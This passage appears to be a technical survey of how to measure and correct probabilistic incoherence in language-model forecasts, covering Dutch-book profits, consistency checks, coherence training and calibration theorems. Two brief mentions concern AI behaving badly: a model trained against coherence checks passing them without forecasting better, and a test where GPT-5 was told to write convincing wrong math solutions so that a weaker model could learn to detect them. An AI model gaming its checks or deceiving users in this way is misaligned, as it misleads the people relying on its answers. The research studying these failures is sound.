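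The measure is zero for every coherent set of probabilities, including 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, which the semantic loss penalizes. It is also zero for Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The result depends on which events are included. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so a low profit on a few simple events is weak evidence of coherence on a larger set.

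### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges. Combinations of these ranges form 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They gave each model the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name, and asked about each event in a separate session, as if 14 different users were asking.

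The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, of which rounding its answers to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. On an average stock-day, every coherent set of probabilities differed from at least one of its 14 answers by about 20 percentage points or more.

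Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 for an event that occurred, 0 for one that didn't). Even so, the more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Better models may do better at both. Incoherence can also raise the Brier score directly, since suitably correcting incoherent probabilities always lowers it. Some of the models may have seen the later stock prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

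A user can't tell from a correlation across models which of one model's answers to distrust. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) examined each model's answers separately, using questions with exact answers. For example, a model might give a source a 0.6 chance of being careful, and give the source's claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so a direct answer of 0.80 would be incoherent. The average gap between the direct answer and the probability implied by the model's other answers was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and larger for the five other models.

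In all seven models, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between it and the indirect calculation was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because when two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. Where the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the indirect calculation had the larger average error for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

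#### What makes the profit larger or smaller

Andrews and Sarkar studied how the choice of questions affects the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities. One test compared sets of eight events about two stocks, A and B, with four events about one stock alone and four about both. In the linked sets, the four joint events split a single event into its parts, such as A falling in the lowest range while B falls in each of its four ranges. In the other sets, the joint events were spread over all of A's ranges. The average profit from betting against the model was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with one stock on two days. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse at judging joint events, because the linked sets have one more rule for it to break and so may reveal incoherence that the other sets miss.

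Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added short notes to the prompt, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the model less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. The gut-feeling note may have this effect because it pulls every answer toward 70%. If a model would otherwise give an event 40% and its complement 60%, this raises both, and they no longer add up to 100%.

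Relevant information didn't reliably make answers more coherent. A list of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but instructions to count those returns and start from the resulting proportions made the answers much less coherent. Naming the company and adding a news headline also increased the profit from betting against the answers. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

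When the researchers put all 14 questions into one prompt, the profit nearly vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect when they looked for Dutch books against three other models in 30 scenarios. When they used separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. These models can evidently follow the rules when their other answers are in the context, but that doesn't help users who each ask one question, because no user's chat includes the answers given to the others.

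### Ten checks for forecasters

We can't yet score a model's forecast about 2028, but we can check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A language model turns forecasting questions into groups of related ones, the forecaster answers each question separately, and the test measures how badly the answers break one of ten consistency rules.

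Their measure is also the trader's guaranteed profit, but the prices move as the trader bets. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, the profit is log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.7 and a paraphrase of it 0.4. The trader moves both prices to 0.555, found by averaging their log odds, and earns a total of 0.095 whether or not the event happens.

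For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The logarithmic measure gives 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. The linear program gives 0.05 for both, because each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. The logarithmic measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can change the odds a lot.

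Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. They also compared the profits with Brier scores across a range of 2024 models and prompts, leaving out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. A positive correlation in the table means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

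| Check | Rule | Prediction market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B, and no less likely than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A or B, and no likelier than P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
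| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well a model followed the negation rule, which many methods in earlier sections rely on, was an unreliable indicator of its accuracy here. Following the rule for conditional probabilities was a much better indicator, perhaps because that rule is harder to satisfy without a good understanding of how events are related. General ability probably explains part of these correlations, since error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also correlated with the same Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38).

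#### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

The calculation also produces the consistent prices at which the trader stops, such as 0.555 in the example. Paleka and colleagues used these prices as corrected forecasts in ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the system generates related questions, asks the original forecaster about all of them, and returns the corrected probability.

Even this correction doesn't guarantee that the new forecasts satisfy the rule it uses. Suppose the original forecaster gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The system corrects the first forecast to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, but corrects the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third, so the two still disagree. Repeating the procedure helps, but it requires asking the model many more questions.

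Correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for negation and paraphrase made them more consistent on those two rules, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on the other rules. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained to reduce the profit from betting against it could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

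Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded good forecasts but not consistency. On the test of Paleka and colleagues, the guaranteed profit from betting against the model fell by 15% overall and by 75% for the "and" rule, but consistency on negation got worse.

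### Why answers depend on phrasing

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models directly against a bettor. The paper begins with a theorem about why ordinary training leaves a model with probabilities that a bettor can exploit. Suppose two authors write equally often, and the first always asserts claim A while the second always denies it. The first uses a formal style 70% of the time and the second 30%.

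A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. A bettor can buy A at 0.3, sell it at 0.7, and keep 0.4 per pair of bets whether A is true or not. Within each context the probabilities are coherent, since "not A" gets 0.3 in the formal context and 0.7 in the informal one. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the inconsistency between contexts, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

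Style is evidence about which author is writing, so taking it into account is not a mistake when predicting text. It becomes a problem when people use the model to answer questions, because a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about A. The theorem covers only models trained purely to predict text. Chat models are trained further, so whether they have the same problem is an empirical question.

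Dragonevskiy tested four chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, having planned in writing to abandon the project if the median profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, so this condition was met. Dragonevskiy reports the failure and then examines differences between formats, which had not been part of the main measure. Betting on the gap between a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question gave an average profit of 0.151 against Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.021 against the 3B version and 0.064 against the 7B version.

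Some apparent incoherence can come from how a researcher reads the answers. Dragonevskiy takes each probability from the first token of the reply. In a discarded earlier run, the letter labeling one option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers.

### Training against the bettor

Finding every possible clash among many claims can take too much computation, so the bettor in these experiments uses only pairs. For a claim and its negation, the largest profit is

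|p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2

and for two phrasings of the same claim it is

|p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2

The first loss was

L = task loss + λ × profit

The task loss trains the model to answer labeled factual questions correctly, so this method uses labels from the start. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds. To answer chain questions, the model must combine several comparisons.

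| | Untrained | Task loss only | Task loss and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the profit on negation, but the averages combine runs with very different results. In one run, the model became coherent and kept its accuracy, at 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chain questions. In two others, accuracy on chain questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that models had collapsed in two ways, and the bettor can't profit against either. This example uses invented probabilities for a true claim.

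| Answers | p(A) | p(not A) | Profit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Confident but wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

Contrast-consistent search includes a confidence term to prevent the case in the second row, but such a term would reward the case in the third row as much as the first. The last column distinguishes all three cases, but computing it requires labels.

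#### Adding a calibration term

The second version of the loss includes this squared error, which Dragonevskiy calls a calibration anchor:

L = task loss + λ × profit + μ(p − t)²

t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The term applies to claims with known answers, including their negations, but not to claims about made-up entities, for which 0.5 is a reasonable answer. Dragonevskiy later trained a version with the calibration term but no betting penalty, to find out how much each contributed. The table gives averages over ten seeds. An example of transitivity is that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C.

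| | Untrained | Task loss only | Task loss and calibration | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from different phrasings | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not reported | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | not reported | 91.4% |

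The calibration term alone cut the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118, because labels for both a claim and its negation already teach the model that the two have opposite truth values. The betting penalty cut it much further, and only the betting penalty made answers depend less on phrasing. The penalty also improved transitivity, a rule the training never tested, whereas training on the task alone made transitivity worse.

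Factual accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.8%, but this is only about half the standard deviation between seeds, so we can safely conclude only that training for coherence did not reduce accuracy. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The calibration term may not be the only reason the model avoided collapse, because in this experiment Dragonevskiy also saved the model at intervals and kept the version with the best combined score for accuracy and coherence on held-out questions.

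A further experiment replaced the formulas with a small network that learned which bets to make. Half the pairs it could bet on were decoys that only looked related and offered no guaranteed profit. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine pairs, up from about half, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as with the formulas. Accuracy on chain questions was lower, at 73.5%. A learned bettor could be useful for ordinary text, where nobody has listed the relations, but Dragonevskiy has not tested it there.

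#### Larger models and remaining limits

Results were mixed for the 7B version of Qwen2.5. The profit from negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit from different phrasings fell only by a factor of 1.9, just short of the required 2. One of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Lowering λ or raising μ prevented collapse in four more runs, but that is too few to show that these changes reliably prevent it. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8B model from another family, where accuracy on facts was 82.2% with all three terms and 77.6% with the task loss alone.

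The untrained 7B model seemed almost perfectly coherent within a single format. Dragonevskiy measured how far its answers were from 50% and found them nearly certain on most items, even though many of the questions were about made-up entities. A model that gives near-certain answers to everything can pass most of these tests, so low profits in larger models may partly reflect overconfidence.

None of this addresses factual hallucination. As Dragonevskiy notes, someone who believes the Earth is flat and draws all the right conclusions from that belief is safe from Dutch books. Any new knowledge has to come from the labels. The evidence also comes from a single author, who used small models and template-based questions and kept the plans made in advance in private files rather than an outside registry.

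### Choosing between clashing forecasts

A bettor's profit shows that forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one to change. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the candidate winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. Moving both forecasts to the nearest coherent pair gives 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this change reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025 but makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

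Yuan and colleagues try to decide which forecast to change from the reasons given for each one. For every question, a language model writes related questions, and a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answers them all and explains its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group and revises the probabilities. Its training loss gives roughly equal weight to the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, violations of the probability rules, and distance from the original forecasts. The last two terms also apply to the generated questions, which have no outcome labels.

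They tested it on 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. The table shows changes relative to the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The middle column covers events whose probabilities must add up to one, and the last covers events that imply one another.

| Method | Brier score | Violations, sums to one | Violations, implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
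| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Zero-shot language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were much less accurate than the trained model, and one made the original forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasons from the trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent probabilities gives about the same improvement without training.

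## What coherence can and cannot guarantee about accuracy

In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, replacing forecasts with the nearest coherent probabilities improved the Brier score by 2.8%, although the correction used no information about the outcomes. A theorem about forecasting helps explain how this is possible. Three other results connect coherence to accuracy or calibration, but two of them define coherence differently.

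### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The nearest pair that adds up to one is 0.7 and 0.3. Using that pair instead lowers the total squared error by 0.02, whether A is true or false.

| What is true | Error of 0.8 and 0.4 | Error of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
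| not A | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that if the probabilities for a finite set of events are incoherent, some coherent set of probabilities has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If they are already coherent, every alternative has a higher total penalty in at least one outcome.

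The penalty has to be proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.6 chance expects a squared error of 0.24 after answering 0.6 and 0.2425 after answering 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because answering 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. The theorem also assumes that the penalty changes continuously with the probabilities and adds up over events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

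For squared error, the proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a point, with a coordinate of 1 for every true event and 0 for every false one. The coherent probabilities are the weighted averages of these points. For A and its negation, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line segment between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the stated probabilities to the outcome that occurs. The perpendicular from (0.8, 0.4) meets the segment at (0.7, 0.3), so by Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared error by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whichever outcome occurs.

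With other constraints, the error can shrink by more than this in some outcomes. Predd and colleagues give an example in which event F happens whenever E does, but a forecaster gives E 0.95 and F only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both. Switching to these forecasts lowers the error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

The penalty determines which coherent probabilities count as nearest. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper penalty has its own measure of distance. The logarithmic penalty would move 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.71 and 0.29.

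#### Why the gain can be small

The guaranteed gain is the square of the distance the probabilities move, so small corrections bring very small gains. When the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, the correction lowers the total squared error by 0.02, but when they add up to 1.02, it lowers the error by only 0.0002. In Andrews and Sarkar's example of three incoherent forecasts about a stock, the reduction is about 0.0004. Correcting a model that is only slightly incoherent therefore guarantees little improvement, even if the model is very inaccurate.

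The guarantee also covers only the total error, as in the election example of Yuan and colleagues. When the probabilities given to A and its negation change from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, one of them becomes less accurate whether or not A is true. If A is true, the squared error on A rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and if A is false, the squared error on its negation rises from 0.36 to 0.49.

Lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct yes/no answers. If a model gives claim A a probability of 0.45 and its negation 0.35, it rejects both and is right about one of them. Correcting the probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the model now accepts A. If A is false, the squared error falls by 0.02, but both yes/no answers are now wrong.

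The theorem assumes that the logical relations are correct. Suppose someone treats "a poodle is a cat" and "a poodle is a bird" as negations of each other. If a model gives each claim a probability of 0.2, the correction moves both to 0.5. Since both claims are false, this raises the total squared error from 0.08 to 0.50.

For squared error, Dragonevskiy extends the result to show that enforcing only some of the relations in a set of claims also helps, and concludes that penalizing incoherence need not conflict with accuracy at the optimum. But a training penalty for incoherence doesn't necessarily move a model to the *nearest* coherent probabilities, so the theorem doesn't rule out the collapses in Dragonevskiy's training runs.

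### What incoherence proves about calibration

Predictions are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7 are true. Checking this normally requires true/false labels. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows how much can be proved about calibration using only a model's answers and the logical relations between claims.

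Coherent answers can be badly calibrated. If a model always assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation, its answers are coherent even if such claims are true only half the time, so no test of coherence can detect the error.

Incoherent answers can also be calibrated if we look at each question separately. In the first two rows of the table below, the model's probabilities add up to 0.5 and 1.5, so it is incoherent both times. Suppose these are the only two cases, they occur equally often, and A is true exactly when the model gives it a probability of 1. Then claims given 0 are never true, claims given 1 are always true, and claims given 0.5 are true half the time.

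| Probability of A | Probability of not A | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Making the first two rows coherent would reduce their squared error but worsen their calibration. The nearest coherent pairs are 0.25 and 0.75 for the first row, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the second. In both cases, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But the model now gives 0.25 to claims that are never true and 0.75 to claims that are always true, so it is no longer calibrated on either question. Kato points out that answers corrected this way pass every test of coherence, even though their calibration error may have increased.

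Calibration does require coherence on average. If a model's answers to each question are calibrated, their average equals how often that claim is true, and frequencies obey the rules of probability. If its answers to "A?" and "not A?" both average 0.8, the answers to at least one of the questions must be miscalibrated. We can't tell which from the answers, and we couldn't detect the miscalibration from either average alone.

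#### The largest error that can be proved

Averages can miss errors that the individual answers reveal. Suppose all four rows of the table are equally common. The average answer to each question is then 0.5, and these averages are coherent. To find how much error can be proved from the individual answers, Kato finds the logically possible pattern of true and false claims that makes the model look best calibrated. The calibration error that remains is a lower bound on the real error. The bound is sharp, meaning that nobody could prove a larger one without labels or further assumptions.

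In the most favorable pattern here, A is true exactly when the model gives it a probability of 1. All the answers about A are then calibrated, and so are the answers of 0.5 about its negation. But the negation is always true when the model gives it 0.75 and never true when the model gives it 0.25. These answers make up half of the cases, and each is off by 0.25. Averaged over all cases and both questions, the error is 0.25 × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

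The average distance to the nearest coherent probabilities is 3/16 per question. Reporting this distance as the calibration error of the separate questions would overstate what the answers prove by a factor of three.

Kato also expresses the sharp bound as the largest average profit a bettor can make. The bettor's stake on each question can depend only on the answer to that question, and the payout for each case assumes the worst outcome for the bettor. The bettors in earlier Dutch book tests could see all the related answers at once, so they could also profit from the harmless incoherence in the first two rows.

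Small changes in the answers can change the sharp bound a lot. If only the first two rows occur and the two answers of 0.5 become 0.499 and 0.501, the bound jumps from zero to more than 0.25. The two cases now get different answers, so being right half the time overall no longer makes the answers calibrated. Rounding them to two decimals would bring the bound back to zero. Kato therefore limits how quickly the bettor's stakes can change as the answers change. This gives a smaller but more stable bound, which is still positive whenever the sharp one is.

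#### The preregistered study

Kato tested four systems on sorting news stories into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The systems were Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text; Eikos-4B, an open-weight model of the same kind; Qwen3.5-4B, the model Eikos-4B is based on; and a DeBERTa classifier built for natural language inference. Each system chose among all the labels, and separately judged whether each label applied and whether it did not. For the encyclopedia entries, it also judged combinations such as "X or Y".

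Kato registered the analysis before collecting the main data. The results are certificates, which are lower bounds on the calibration error. If the study's assumptions hold, the probability that any of them is too high is at most 5%.

| System | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

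All seven certificates were positive, and each first became positive after between 170 and 1,580 items. Jev failed the pilot criterion on the encyclopedia entries, so Kato collected no further data for that pair. When Kato used the labels to estimate the calibration errors directly, the certificates were about half to nine tenths of the estimates. Incoherence therefore revealed a large part of the error in these systems, although the estimates also contain errors.

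Most of the evidence was in simple averages. Bettors whose stakes ignored the individual answers found nearly as much error as bettors who could adjust their stakes to each answer. This suggests that a user who only checks whether the average probabilities of "X" and "not X" add up to one may learn most of what these certificates show.

A certificate of zero would not have been evidence of good calibration, because a coherent model gets zero no matter how wrong it is. A higher certificate also doesn't prove that one model is worse calibrated than another, because each certificate is only a lower bound and the other model's actual error may be larger. If the facts change but the model's answers don't, the certificate stays the same.

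### Choosing the most predictable set of answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* presents a theory of methods such as internal coherence maximization, which look for labels that predict one another. In this theory, a set of answers is more coherent if the pretrained model gives it a higher joint probability. We can call this joint predictability to distinguish it from the coherence of probabilities.

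The paper illustrates this with an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is the most popular sauce on burgers and ketchup is the most popular on fries, each at 35% against 30% for mayonnaise. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately therefore gives mustard and ketchup, but the most probable combination is mayonnaise on both. Both combinations are logically possible, and all these percentages come from one distribution, so neither logic nor the rules of probability determines which to choose.

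A more probable set of answers also has a shorter description. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. So searching for jointly predictable answers is the same as searching for the answers the pretrained model can compress most.

#### The guarantee and its limits

The theory's main guarantee uses labels. Suppose we have N randomly chosen labeled questions, and we pick the set of answers that best balances accuracy on them against a penalty for long descriptions. If the pretrained model needs K bits to describe the correct answers to all the questions, labeled and unlabeled, then with probability 1 − δ,

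accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4K + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

The guaranteed accuracy is higher when the model can already predict the correct answers easily. With 10,000 questions, 5,000 labels and δ at 5%, a model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 after seeing the earlier ones has a K of about 145 bits and a guaranteed accuracy of about 66%. If that probability is 0.93, K is about 1,047 bits and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 8%. Actual accuracy may be much higher, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting results.

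A further theorem compares priors, the starting probabilities that determine how long each description is. It concerns the worst outcomes, which are very unlikely. For these, a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the data. The researchers argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior. They caution that the prior with the highest lower bound may not give the highest accuracy in typical cases, and they didn't compare their method with other ways of penalizing complicated answers.

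Neither result fully covers searches that use no labels. The paper conjectures, on heuristic grounds, that maximizing joint predictability alone is equivalent to the procedure with labels for a well-chosen number of unlabeled questions. With too many, the answers could fit one another while no longer matching what the model learned in training.

Even a perfect search can fail when the prior is poor. For example, Mahbub and colleagues found that more accurate survey labels were less predictable for three countries.

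#### The experiments

In one experiment, GPT-5 was told to write either honest solutions or convincing wrong ones for groups of about five related math problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. But when it read the solutions in a group together, the probabilities of the honest ones rose more. A weak model's predictions may therefore help detect errors that it can't recognize directly. However, these errors were deliberate, and the same test might not catch mistakes that arise naturally.

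Another experiment tried to improve Llama 3.2 1B's answers to GSM8K math problems. The program repeatedly replaced some of the model's answers with new ones that the model generated after being shown its other answers. In the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. On separate test questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

The average of each run's highest score was 45.9%, but finding the best round requires labels, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different test conditions, so the procedure may mostly have brought out an ability that the initial prompts did not. In early runs, answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, predictable and inaccurate pattern. The researchers reduced this by generating half of the new answers with the original prompt.

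They also tested whether base models or chat-trained models make better priors. For eight chatbots, they compared the joint predictability of each chatbot's answers with its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. As the prior grew larger, the two measures came to agree more when it was a base model than when it was a chat-trained one. This fits the theory, but eight chatbots is a small sample, and the votes reflect people's preferences as well as accuracy.

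### Giving equivalent questions the same answer

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent inputs, such as two paraphrases of a question. They prove that replacing a model with the nearest coherent one never increases its distance from the ideal model, on average over inputs. This is what they mean by monotonic improvement.

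The proof uses the same geometry as the theorem of Predd and colleagues, with the ideal model in place of the true outcome. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.5 in another. If the wordings are equally common, the nearest coherent answer is 0.7 for both. If the ideal model gives the same answer to both wordings, moving to 0.7 reduces the total squared distance from that answer by 0.08, whatever the answer is. But if the ideal answer is 0.2, the model is still 0.5 too high on both wordings.

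The guarantee depends on the ideal model being coherent. For a claim and its negation, logic ensures that the truth satisfies the constraint. For paraphrases, someone has to decide which questions are equivalent. "Did the minister resign after the scandal?" and "Did the scandal make the minister resign?" look alike, but one is about timing and the other is about cause. If the model already gives the ideal answers, 0.9 and 0.5, averaging them makes both worse.

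Mohri and colleagues also cover the case where the assumption nearly holds. For squared error, the correction is still certain to improve the model if the ideal model's distance from the coherent set is less than a quarter of the distance the correction moves the original model. Checking this would require knowing how far the ideal model is from the coherent set. With only a sample of inputs, the guarantee weakens further, because a correction that stays closest to the original model on the sample may be farther from the ideal model overall.

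The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. If the distance is relative entropy, the average logarithmic penalty is guaranteed not to increase. Mohri and colleagues show that a single correction is guaranteed to improve every measure in a family only under restrictive conditions. These results apply to an exact mathematical correction, which ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases may not achieve.

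### How the facts enter

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the false claim "a poodle is a cat" and 0.3 to its negation. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which lower the squared error only from 1.30 to 1.28. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would be more accurate but no more coherent, so choosing them requires information about poodles. Kato's method would detect no problem with 0.8 and 0.2, and making the answers match across paraphrases could leave the model equally wrong in every wording. A search for jointly predictable labels would reject the claim only if what the model learned in pretraining, or a label that someone added, made "false" the more predictable label.
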